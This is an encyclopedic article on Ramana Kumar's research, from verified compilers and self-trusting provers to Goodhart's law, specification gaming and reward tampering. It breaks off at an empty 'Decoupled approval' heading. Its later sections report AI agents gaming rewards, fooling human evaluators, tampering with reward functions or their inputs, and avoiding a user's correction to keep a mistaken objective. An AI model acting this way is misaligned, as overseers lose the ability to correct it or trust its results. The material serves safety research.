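# Ramana Kumar's work on Goodhart's law, reward tampering and the sharp left turn

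## Verified software and provers that reason about themselves

Ramana Kumar is a computer scientist who has worked on formal verification and AI safety. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that hardware or software behaves correctly. AI safety studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their designers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Kumar's main contribution to verification is joint work on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In AI safety, Kumar has written, mostly with co-authors, about Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it) and reward tampering (an agent raises its reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task). Kumar has also written about the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise far but its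 alignment with human intentions does not.

Much of this work concerns differences between what a system does and its specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. The specification for a sorting program might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, designers supply a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour during training. Kumar started with software whose specification people can write down exactly. The main tool for checking such software is the proof assistant, or prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Kumar used a prover called HOL4.

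Kumar was a 2011 Gates Cambridge scholar at Peterhouse, Cambridge, studying for a doctorate in computer science (Gates Cambridge, *Ramana Kumar*). Kumar submitted the dissertation in May 2015 and by 2017 was a researcher at Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO. A later profile on the website of ECOOP, a programming conference, gives Kumar's affiliation as DeepMind (ECOOP, *Ramana Kumar*). Kumar had left DeepMind by 4 June 2024, when the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) listed Kumar as a signatory "formerly Google DeepMind".

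### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into the binary instructions a processor runs. If the compiler has a fault, a proof about the source program may not hold for the code that runs. To rule this out, one needs a mathematical semantics for the source language, a mathematical model of the processor, and the compiler itself as a function from programs to machine code. One then proves that, for every source program, the machine code behaves in the processor model exactly as the semantics prescribes. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) describes a version in which the source language is a large subset of Standard ML and the processor is the common x86-64.

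*Computational Logic* (2017) raises the remaining question of how to turn a correct compiler into binary. Using an ordinary compiler would bring back the doubt that the proof removed, so the CakeML team used HOL4 to produce the binary in four steps.

1. They wrote the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and proved the theorem above about it.
2. An automatic tool translated that function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computes the function.
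3. HOL4 evaluated the function, by logical inference, on that same program. The result was a theorem of the form "compiling the compiler yields these numbers", the numbers being machine code.
4. Chaining the theorems together, the team concluded that this machine code implements the verified compiler.

Kumar named the method proof-grounded bootstrapping. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture described an attack in which a contaminated compiler recognises its own source code and reinserts a Trojan horse whenever someone recompiles it, leaving no trace in the source. Proof-grounded bootstrapping does not use a compiler executable to compile the compiler, so an attacker would have to contaminate the proof assistant instead.

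Kumar was explicit about what users must still trust. They must trust the hardware and the model of it. The x86-64 model covered only some of the instructions available to ordinary programs, treated memory as flat, and assumed that system calls to read and write characters work. Users must also trust HOL4, which checked the proofs, as well as a C wrapper of about 30 lines that sets up the starting state and the unverified C compiler that builds it. Someone also has to read the final theorem and judge whether it captures what they wanted. Further work can reduce some of this trust. For example, Hrutvik Kanabar, a doctoral student at Kent, has been checking CakeML's model of the Arm processor against Arm's official one, according to a project page hosted by Imperial College London.

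### A logic formalised inside itself

All of these proofs depend on HOL4, so the natural next target for verification is the proof assistant itself. In systems of this kind, only a small core called the kernel can create theorems, so a fault there can let a false theorem through. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes gaps in an implementation of higher-order logic (HOL), the logic that HOL4 and its relative HOL Light implement. One gap let a user alter text strings after a theorem was proved, so that the theorem came to state something nobody had proved.

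In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues verified the kernel of HOL Light, extending work by John Harrison that had left out the rules for making definitions. They first gave HOL a formal semantics in which each type stands for a non-empty set and each term for a member of its type's set. They then proved the inference rules sound, meaning that anything derived by the rules is true in every model (an interpretation that satisfies the axioms). Finally, they wrote the kernel as functions in the logic, proved that the functions follow the rules, and translated them automatically into CakeML, with a proof for each translation. Every theorem the resulting kernel produces is therefore true under the semantics.

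Kumar and colleagues did all this in HOL4, so the work formalises HOL within HOL. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents any consistent system of sufficient strength from proving its own consistency, but it does not rule out this kind of soundness proof, because soundness is a weaker property. Soundness concerns what follows if a model exists, and leaves open whether one does. They proved consistency outright only for HOL without its axiom of infinity. For the full logic they needed an added assumption about sets.

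*Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in a prover might let it prove itself free of bugs, so anyone who relies on prover A's verdict about prover B is trusting A, even when A and B are the same program. Kumar had already conceded this in the dissertation, but replied that other provers could in principle recheck the exported proofs, so nobody has to trust HOL4 in particular. Kumar added that the proofs were too large for this to be practical yet. By 2019, nobody had checked the CakeML compiler's correctness proof with a prover that itself ran in CakeML. According to *Metamath Zero* (2019), CakeML's dialect of ML was not rich enough to run HOL4, and Candle, the simpler prover that does run in CakeML, could not handle many of the idioms in that proof. The project had made the set of things to trust much smaller, which was useful, but it did not have a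 prover that could verify itself.

### The self-trust problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, raised a related question. Kumar was a research associate there. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered an AI system that improves itself by building a smarter successor. The first system has to check the successor's behaviour by reasoning in general terms, because if it could work out in advance everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. They called this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

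Formal logic gives a clean model of this. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and suppose its successor will follow the same rule. Before building the successor, the agent must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe. To get from there to the safety of the action, it needs this principle for every relevant statement φ:

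T proves: if φ is provable in T, then φ.

The principle makes T inconsistent, though it looks harmless. When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the principle amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable in T", which is the claim that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a sufficiently strong system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Löb's theorem is stronger and shows that if T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for any particular φ, then T already proves φ. So if T proves the principle for all statements, it proves all statements, including that every action is safe.

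One workaround is to have a system T100 that can trust proofs in a weaker system T99, which can trust T98, and so on. Each successor must then reason in a weaker system than its parent, and after a hundred generations the last system cannot trust any successor's proofs. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a second set of slides from the same year as their Asilomar talk, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described a dilemma in which too little self-trust rules out even simple self-modifications and too much makes reasoning about successors unsound.

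### Proof-producing reflection

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built a version of the principle that does not collapse and implemented it in HOL4. They distinguished outer HOL, the logic one reasons in, from inner HOL, the formalised copy inside it. For a given statement φ, their software proves in outer HOL that if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ.

The earlier soundness theorem shows that any statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. The new part of the argument constructs a particular model in which the inner copy of φ has the same meaning as φ itself. Their software builds this model definition by definition, so that, for example, the inner symbol for "successor of a number" denotes a faithful copy of the real successor function. It then works through φ from its smallest parts upwards, proving at each stage that the inner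 and outer meanings agree. So if the inner copy of φ is provable in inner HOL, it is true in this model, and therefore φ itself is true.

By Gödel's theorem, such a result needs an extra assumption, in this case a large-cardinal assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type in outer HOL is as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable infinity with two properties: the set of all subsets of any smaller set is still smaller, and so is any union of fewer than that many smaller sets. A collection of that size can contain a model of set theory, and hence a model of HOL. Set theorists routinely study this assumption, although the usual axioms do not prove it.

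The need to assume an inaccessible cardinal also explains why nobody can use the principle again one level down. The proof in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL and may not assume an inaccessible, so it cannot apply the principle to a further copy of HOL inside itself. If the inner proof is allowed to assume one inaccessible, the outer theorem needs two, one larger than the other. In general, trusting proofs that assume n nested inaccessibles requires n + 1 of them, so this is another case of descending trust.

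Model polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's that predates the paper, eases the problem by tying the number of cardinals to the number of updates still to come. The paper's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If every version has to keep the original proof checker, a single use of reflection is enough. The hard case is a system that may replace the checker too. Write Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates", and LCA(t) for the assumption of t nested inaccessibles. The system installs v only on receiving a proof that, for all t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves the following for any fixed v:

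If "for all t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)" is provable, then for all t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

Reflection has again used up one cardinal. To show that the original system, v0, is safe for t + 1 updates, we assume LCA(t + 1). The first update uses one of the t + 1, so any version v that passes the check has to be safe for only t more, and the theorem proves this from LCA(t + 1). The update already used therefore offsets the extra cardinal. The original system meets the standard it imposes on its successors, and a successor can reuse the same argument in its own proof. Guaranteeing safety for every t requires assuming LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a still larger cardinal, a Mahlo cardinal, supplies a model in which all these assumptions hold.

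MIRI's *New paper*, a summary for general readers, names HOL's polymorphism as the most important source of unexpected difficulty. A single HOL definition can apply at infinitely many types, so the software has to pick out the finitely many cases that a given φ uses, keep their copies distinct and build a model that fits them all. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 of proof script.

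### Toy agents in Botworld

The next step was to build an agent that used the principle. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from advanced technology, recommended a grant of $36,750. Its page *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) describes the plan to build a toy model of agents that use these partial solutions to reason about modifying themselves. The model was set in Botworld, a grid world whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent has two parts. A sophisticated, untrusted program called the suggester proposes an action with a proof that it will turn out no worse than a default. A simple, trustworthy program called the verifier checks the proof and falls back on the default if the check fails. The aim was to build an agent of this kind that could turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same design.

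Nobody finished that agent. Soares (2016) reported in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the project was "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) presented *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* at a conference in Asilomar. They reported a formalised Botworld, a design for the two-part agent and a partial proof that the design was correct, but the library for model polymorphism was still in progress. One obstacle was that CakeML had no verified way to run a program supplied as data, so they had to splice the suggester's code into the verifier's. Another was that the suggester's proof had to include an internal copy of Botworld and much else, while the running time of the 2015 software grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that the remaining work would take four person-years, on top of more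 than 25 already spent on prerequisites such as CakeML. By then they had recast the project as an attempt to find out how far proof technology was from the goal, and it did answer that question.

### What the proofs can support

The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had anonymous experts review the 2015 paper, and several doubted that the problem would ever arise. One expected real agents to reason heuristically, using logic when it is useful, and not to run on proofs. Another thought that a system reasoning in probabilities, with the kind of evidence people have about their own reliability, would probably not face the problem. An external reviewer pointed out that the paper had no worked example of a self-updating program. Soares agreed with most of this, and replied that building AI out of provers was never the aim. He added that the self-referential paradoxes are not limited to logic,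 because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably will not work well either. They still disagreed about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and no theorem about HOL can settle that. The wider question is still open, though Demski has since sketched results, in *Understanding Trust*, on self-trust for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

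The verified tools have fared better than the self-modifying agent. The MaRDI portal's *Ramana Kumar* lists a later paper that presents Candle as a verified implementation of HOL Light. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reused the lower half of the CakeML compiler for a low-level systems language. *Baking for Dafny* (2025), which Amazon funded, connected CakeML to Dafny, a language whose programs carry their own specifications. All of these have a precise account of correct behaviour, which the Botworld agent's real-world counterparts lack.

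Kumar and Fallenstein had made this point at Asilomar. They wrote in their slides that "Proofs are premature" because specifications for AI were still unclear, and the first item in their outlook for the field was "Specifications Needed!" They did think people would eventually want a formal argument for highly reliable systems. But even a flawless proof shows only that the running code meets the written specification, not that the specification captures what people wanted. If a verifier in Botworld checks proofs against a badly chosen measure of utility, it will approve bad actions that have valid proofs.

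## Goodhart's law as a map of specification problems

Designers can rarely write down their true objective, U*, so they optimise a proxy, U, that they can measure. A verifier that checks proofs against a badly chosen measure is one example of this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975 for monetary policy, and AI safety researchers apply it to U and U*.

### Four ways a proxy fails

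Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. Readers of Garrabrant's original post illustrated the four mechanisms with height as a proxy for basketball ability.

- Regressional: selecting for a high U also selects for the difference between U and U*. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest player is usually not the best.
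- Extremal: very high values of U lie outside the range in which U and U* went together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises U in a way that does not affect U*. A team that puts its players in high heels gets taller players who play worse.
- Adversarial: another agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. A young player who knows that scouts favour height exaggerates it.

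The regressional effect is easy to work out in numbers. Suppose U is U* plus independent noise, and both U* and the noise follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of a candidate that scores u is then:

E[U* | U = u] = u × Var(U*) / (Var(U*) + Var(noise))

A candidate scoring U = 4 has an expected U* of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, and luck accounts for the other 2 points on average. If the noise had a variance of 3, the expected U* would be only 1. Choosing the highest score still makes sense, because in this model the expected U* always rises with U, though more slowly. With the original noise variance of 1, a candidate scoring 3 has an expected U* of 1.5.

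Extremal effects can reverse it, and Manheim and Garrabrant divided them into two types. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works only in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In a regime change, the proxy is right within the observed range, but the relationship itself changes beyond it. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

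*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes grouping these four together, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The breadth of the adversarial category also caused trouble for Kumar's attempt to apply the taxonomy.

### Five levels of specification

In 2019 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Kumar used the four effects to classify the ways an AI system can depart from its designers' wishes. They started from an existing scheme with three specifications (ideal, design and revealed) and added two more:

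1. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designers want.
2. The model specification is the best approximation to the ideal within a chosen formalism, such as the best possible reward function over a given set of states.
3. The design specification is the objective the designers actually state, such as the reward function they wrote.
4. The implementation specification is the executable code of the agent and its environment.
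5. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

A problem can enter at each step from one level to the next.

| Gap | Problem | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Choosing a formalism that is workable but expressive enough | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
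| Implementation to revealed | Robustness failures, such as unsafe exploration | None in particular |

In the first gap, U is the best approximation of U* that the formalism allows, but it is maximised at a different point from U*. An agent that optimises U therefore also selects for the difference between U and U*, which is the regressional effect.

Krakovna and Kumar's two main examples come from the second gap. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers wanted an agent to finish the course quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. The agent went in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Following the course was only a local maximum of the reward, better than small variations on it but worse than circling. This is a regime change, because hitting blocks is a good sign of progress only while the boat follows the course.

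The other example is an agent whose reward does not depend on whether it breaks a vase. The intended behaviour does get the maximum reward, but so do many behaviours that break the vase. This is model insufficiency, because the designers care about the vase in every situation and their reward function leaves it out.

Tampering, the subject of the next section, counts as causal because the agent raises U by a route that bypasses U*. Krakovna and Kumar placed mesa-optimisation in the last gap. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system that is itself an optimiser, and its objective can differ from the one in the code even if the code is exactly what the designers wanted. Goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal from correct feedback, seems to belong in that gap too.

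Krakovna and Kumar hoped that one remedy would work for a whole class of problems. For extremal effects, they listed methods that take the proxy less literally. Quantilisation picks at random among the high-scoring options instead of taking the highest, and an impact measure penalises side effects the designers forgot to mention. For causal effects, they listed methods that change what the agent can influence, so that it gains nothing by tampering.

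They were not sure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects, since a poor formalism can also go wrong systematically. For example, if the formalism has no variable for the vase, no reward function can depend on it, so the error enters in the first gap although its effect is extremal. They were also unsure where adversarial effects belong in the mapping. An adversary can exploit any difference between U and U*, so these effects could arise anywhere between the ideal and the implementation.

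Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper that introduced mesa-optimisation, suggested that outer alignment (whether the stated objective is right) corresponds to the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment (whether a learned optimiser pursues the stated objective) to the gap between design and revealed. Krakovna agreed about inner alignment but replied that tampering is an outer alignment problem, because it comes from flaws in implementing the objective. The mapping places tampering below the design level, so outer alignment problems are not confined to the gap between ideal and design.

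In retrospect, Krakovna still endorsed the mapping but had hoped for more discussion of it, and concluded from the low engagement that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than expected. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), however, still uses the four effects to distinguish harmless drift from optimisation that targets a proxy's weaknesses.

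### Specification gaming

The boat race is a case of specification gaming, which literally satisfies an objective without achieving what the designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020), an essay Kumar co-wrote, drew on about 60 examples. Its main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

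They argued that the fault lies in the task specification, not the learning algorithm. When the specification is right, an algorithm's surprising solutions are valuable. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, played a move that astonished Go experts and proved pivotal in its match against Lee Sedol. But if the specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification can matter more as agents improve.

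Learning the reward from human feedback does not remove the problem. In one experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies language models trained for legal reasoning, shows that if a reward measures only surface features of an answer and does not penalise abstaining, the best policy is never to commit to a conclusion. It also reports that the trained model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stayed non-committal, while its correctness did not improve with its score.

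### When more optimisation makes things worse

Since 2019, researchers have formally studied when optimising a proxy harms the true objective and by how much. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell. The regressional formula above predicts a continued rise, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects, since optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. Their results do not fully fit the 2020 essay's argument, because a model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. However, they compared only these two sizes and thought both models too weak for adversarial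 strategies.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as training raises the proxy reward. The paper describes each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies then form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the proxy's and true reward's directions are less than 90 degrees apart, both rewards rise at first. Once the policy reaches a face, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

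True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards. They also derived a rule for stopping training early. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the rule stops training once continuing could lower the true reward. It prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designers underestimate the angle, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall.

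The size of rare errors also matters. Garrabrant had called the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that selection can fail badly even with independent errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A very high score then almost always reflects one huge error, so in the limit, selecting for high U gives no more U* than not selecting. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, U* can grow without bound. The reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, but they thought that errors in practice were probably not independent of quality.

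Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, U* still rises with U, but their correlation among the top-scoring options shrinks to zero. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur with low values of U*, so optimising U drives U* towards its minimum. The harm therefore depends on how errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal. Krakovna and Kumar's map shows where errors enter but does not describe these properties.

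Two papers from 2026 address how much information about U* a proxy needs. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) considered a very capable agent with a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. To be safe, the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can bring at least one about. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to identify about a million. Under their assumptions, the amount of information required quickly becomes impractical, and without it the agent does worse than one acting at random. An agent whose optimisation is limited by the right amount can still do better than random. For their main result, they assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent of one another. To apply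 the theorem in practice, one would mainly need to know how well real reward models generalise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gave a more practical limit for language models trained on people's preferences. Let M be the number of comparisons in the training data and K the amount by which training may move the model away from its starting point (its KL divergence). They proved that the gain in true reward is at most:

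σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

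### Building AI without models of people

These problems are harder to detect when the proxy is human approval, because people use the same judgement to check the results. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggested putting more effort into AI that does not model human preferences or behaviour at all, mainly to preserve independent audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and human reviewers think the design looks good. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, their judgement is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have optimised for approval instead. They compared this to how a student's test score becomes a worse guide to their knowledge of the subject when they study past tests.

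They also worried that bugs can do more harm in a system that knows a lot about people, for instance by causing it to manipulate its operators or pursue human values with the sign reversed. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that models people is slightly more likely to contain unexpected agents with goals of their own.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider the case for avoiding human models decisive, because it is hard to specify useful tasks without modelling people, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a further objection in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. If people oversee how an AI thinks, the AI will probably learn about them to satisfy that oversight, so avoiding human models means giving up oversight that might help a great deal. Garrabrant replied that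 poor oversight and manipulation are separate risks, and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah thought success with very little human modelling was much less likely, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Kumar and Garrabrant noted that training on human text and video is much more likely to produce human models than training in an artificial environment. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of human text, so the proposal to avoid human models is hard to apply to them, but the concern about audits applies directly.

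### Feedback on answers and on reasoning

Another response is to change what the feedback measures. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares feedback on final answers with feedback on individual reasoning steps. Kumar was one of three joint first authors. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written solutions, and measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one mistake, as judged by human annotators. In a trace error, the model therefore meets the proxy, a correct answer, but fails the true objective, correct reasoning.

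The outcome-based method had the model generate solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. The process-based method trained it to imitate the human-written solutions step by step. In both cases the model then made 96 attempts at each test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Uesato and colleagues trained one type of reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right, and another on human labels showing whether the steps so far were correct.

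| Training | How it selected a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

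Step-level feedback made little difference to the final answers but greatly reduced the reasoning mistakes behind correct ones. The estimates of trace error are noisy because annotators often disagreed. With majority voting, for example, the 19.8% estimate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or 31.7% if one was enough.

Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that this was because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They got the best results overall, 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error, by taking the model that had learned human-written steps and training it further against this reward model. They warned that this might be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to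 a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. They argued that judging each action by itself would remove this incentive, but they could not test that claim with school maths.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports part of this, finding that rewarding correct judgements about outcomes can improve a model's checking of individual steps. But step-level feedback from human annotators is expensive, so developers often replace them with another model, which becomes a new proxy. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a trustworthy automatic check of the final answer is hard to game, whereas a learned judge of reasoning steps can be biased and exploitable. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge often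 produced informal, self-questioning reasoning, which suggests that the judge rewarded careful-sounding text more than true claims.

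## Reward tampering and causal models of agents

Victoria Krakovna and Kumar's map classified tampering as a causal Goodhart effect. Designers could try to prevent it by protecting the reward process with locks or encryption, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around them. At DeepMind, Kumar worked with Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Jonathan Uesato and others on designs that would give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it became.

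### Reading incentives off a diagram

To find such designs, they drew decision problems as causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. Solid arrows show which variables can affect which, and dotted arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the main proposals for safe advanced AI this way so that readers could compare the proposals' assumptions.

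An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its utility nodes. Otherwise, influencing the variable cannot increase the agent's utility. A path does not prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. But *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if a graph with a single decision contains such a path, at least one set of numbers consistent with the graph produces the incentive.

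If every path from a variable to the utility nodes runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent gains from influencing that variable only when doing so gives it better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) illustrates this with a fitness tracker. An agent might want to change the user's physical activity for its own sake, but the step count only for the information it carries.

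### Rocks and Diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used a small gridworld called Rocks and Diamonds as their running example. Kumar and Krakovna were co-authors. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step it receives:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

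Each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip either value by stepping on a particular tile.

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it gets 2 per step, whereas the correct function would give 1 − 1 = 0. In the diagram, the intended path from action to reward runs through the objects' positions, but the tampering agent uses a second path that runs through the θ values.

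An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs instead of the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The boat that circled in Coast Runners exploited the reward function as written, without tampering with the function or its inputs.

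### Judging plans by the current reward function

The remedy for tampering with the reward function goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. At time k it maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) over future states S_t, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_t). The agent therefore gains nothing by flipping θ_rock, because it doesn't use the later value to score its plans.

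As a side effect, the agent's objective may change from one step to the next, for instance when the user corrects it. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent the change. In the gridworld, such an agent walks around the user, keeps its mistaken reward function and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered an agent that plans as though its current reward function would govern all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. This design suits people who want to be able to correct the agent, but those more worried about accidental damage to the reward function may prefer an agent that protects it.

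These results depend on assumptions shown in the diagram as missing arrows. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect the function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that the function scores states of the world, not its own future settings.

Everitt and colleagues also analysed agents that treat the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and learn about it from the user. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. However, the agent's desire for information can cause harm, for example if it forcefully interrogates the user. The agent also needs a model of how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, and if that model is wrong, the agent may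 ignore a genuine correction.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Judging plans by the current reward function does not help against fake diamonds, because the function is intact and only its input is false. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In the gridworld, the agent sees the real diamonds before it tampers, and it can later clear its view again. To predict what it will see then, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function that uses those beliefs can give reward for real diamonds and ignore the pictures.

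This assumes that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and that observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Interpretation is difficult because the way the agent encodes its beliefs can change. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in the first of two states. One predictive model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaced one with the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent changes to its predictive model, much as the rock-gathering agent avoided the user. The remedy is again for the agent to plan as though its current model will not change.

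The two remedies are compatible, and under their combined assumptions neither kind of tampering helps the agent. Designers still have to write a good reward function, and Everitt and colleagues left turning the remedies into practical algorithms for later work.

### Decoupled approval

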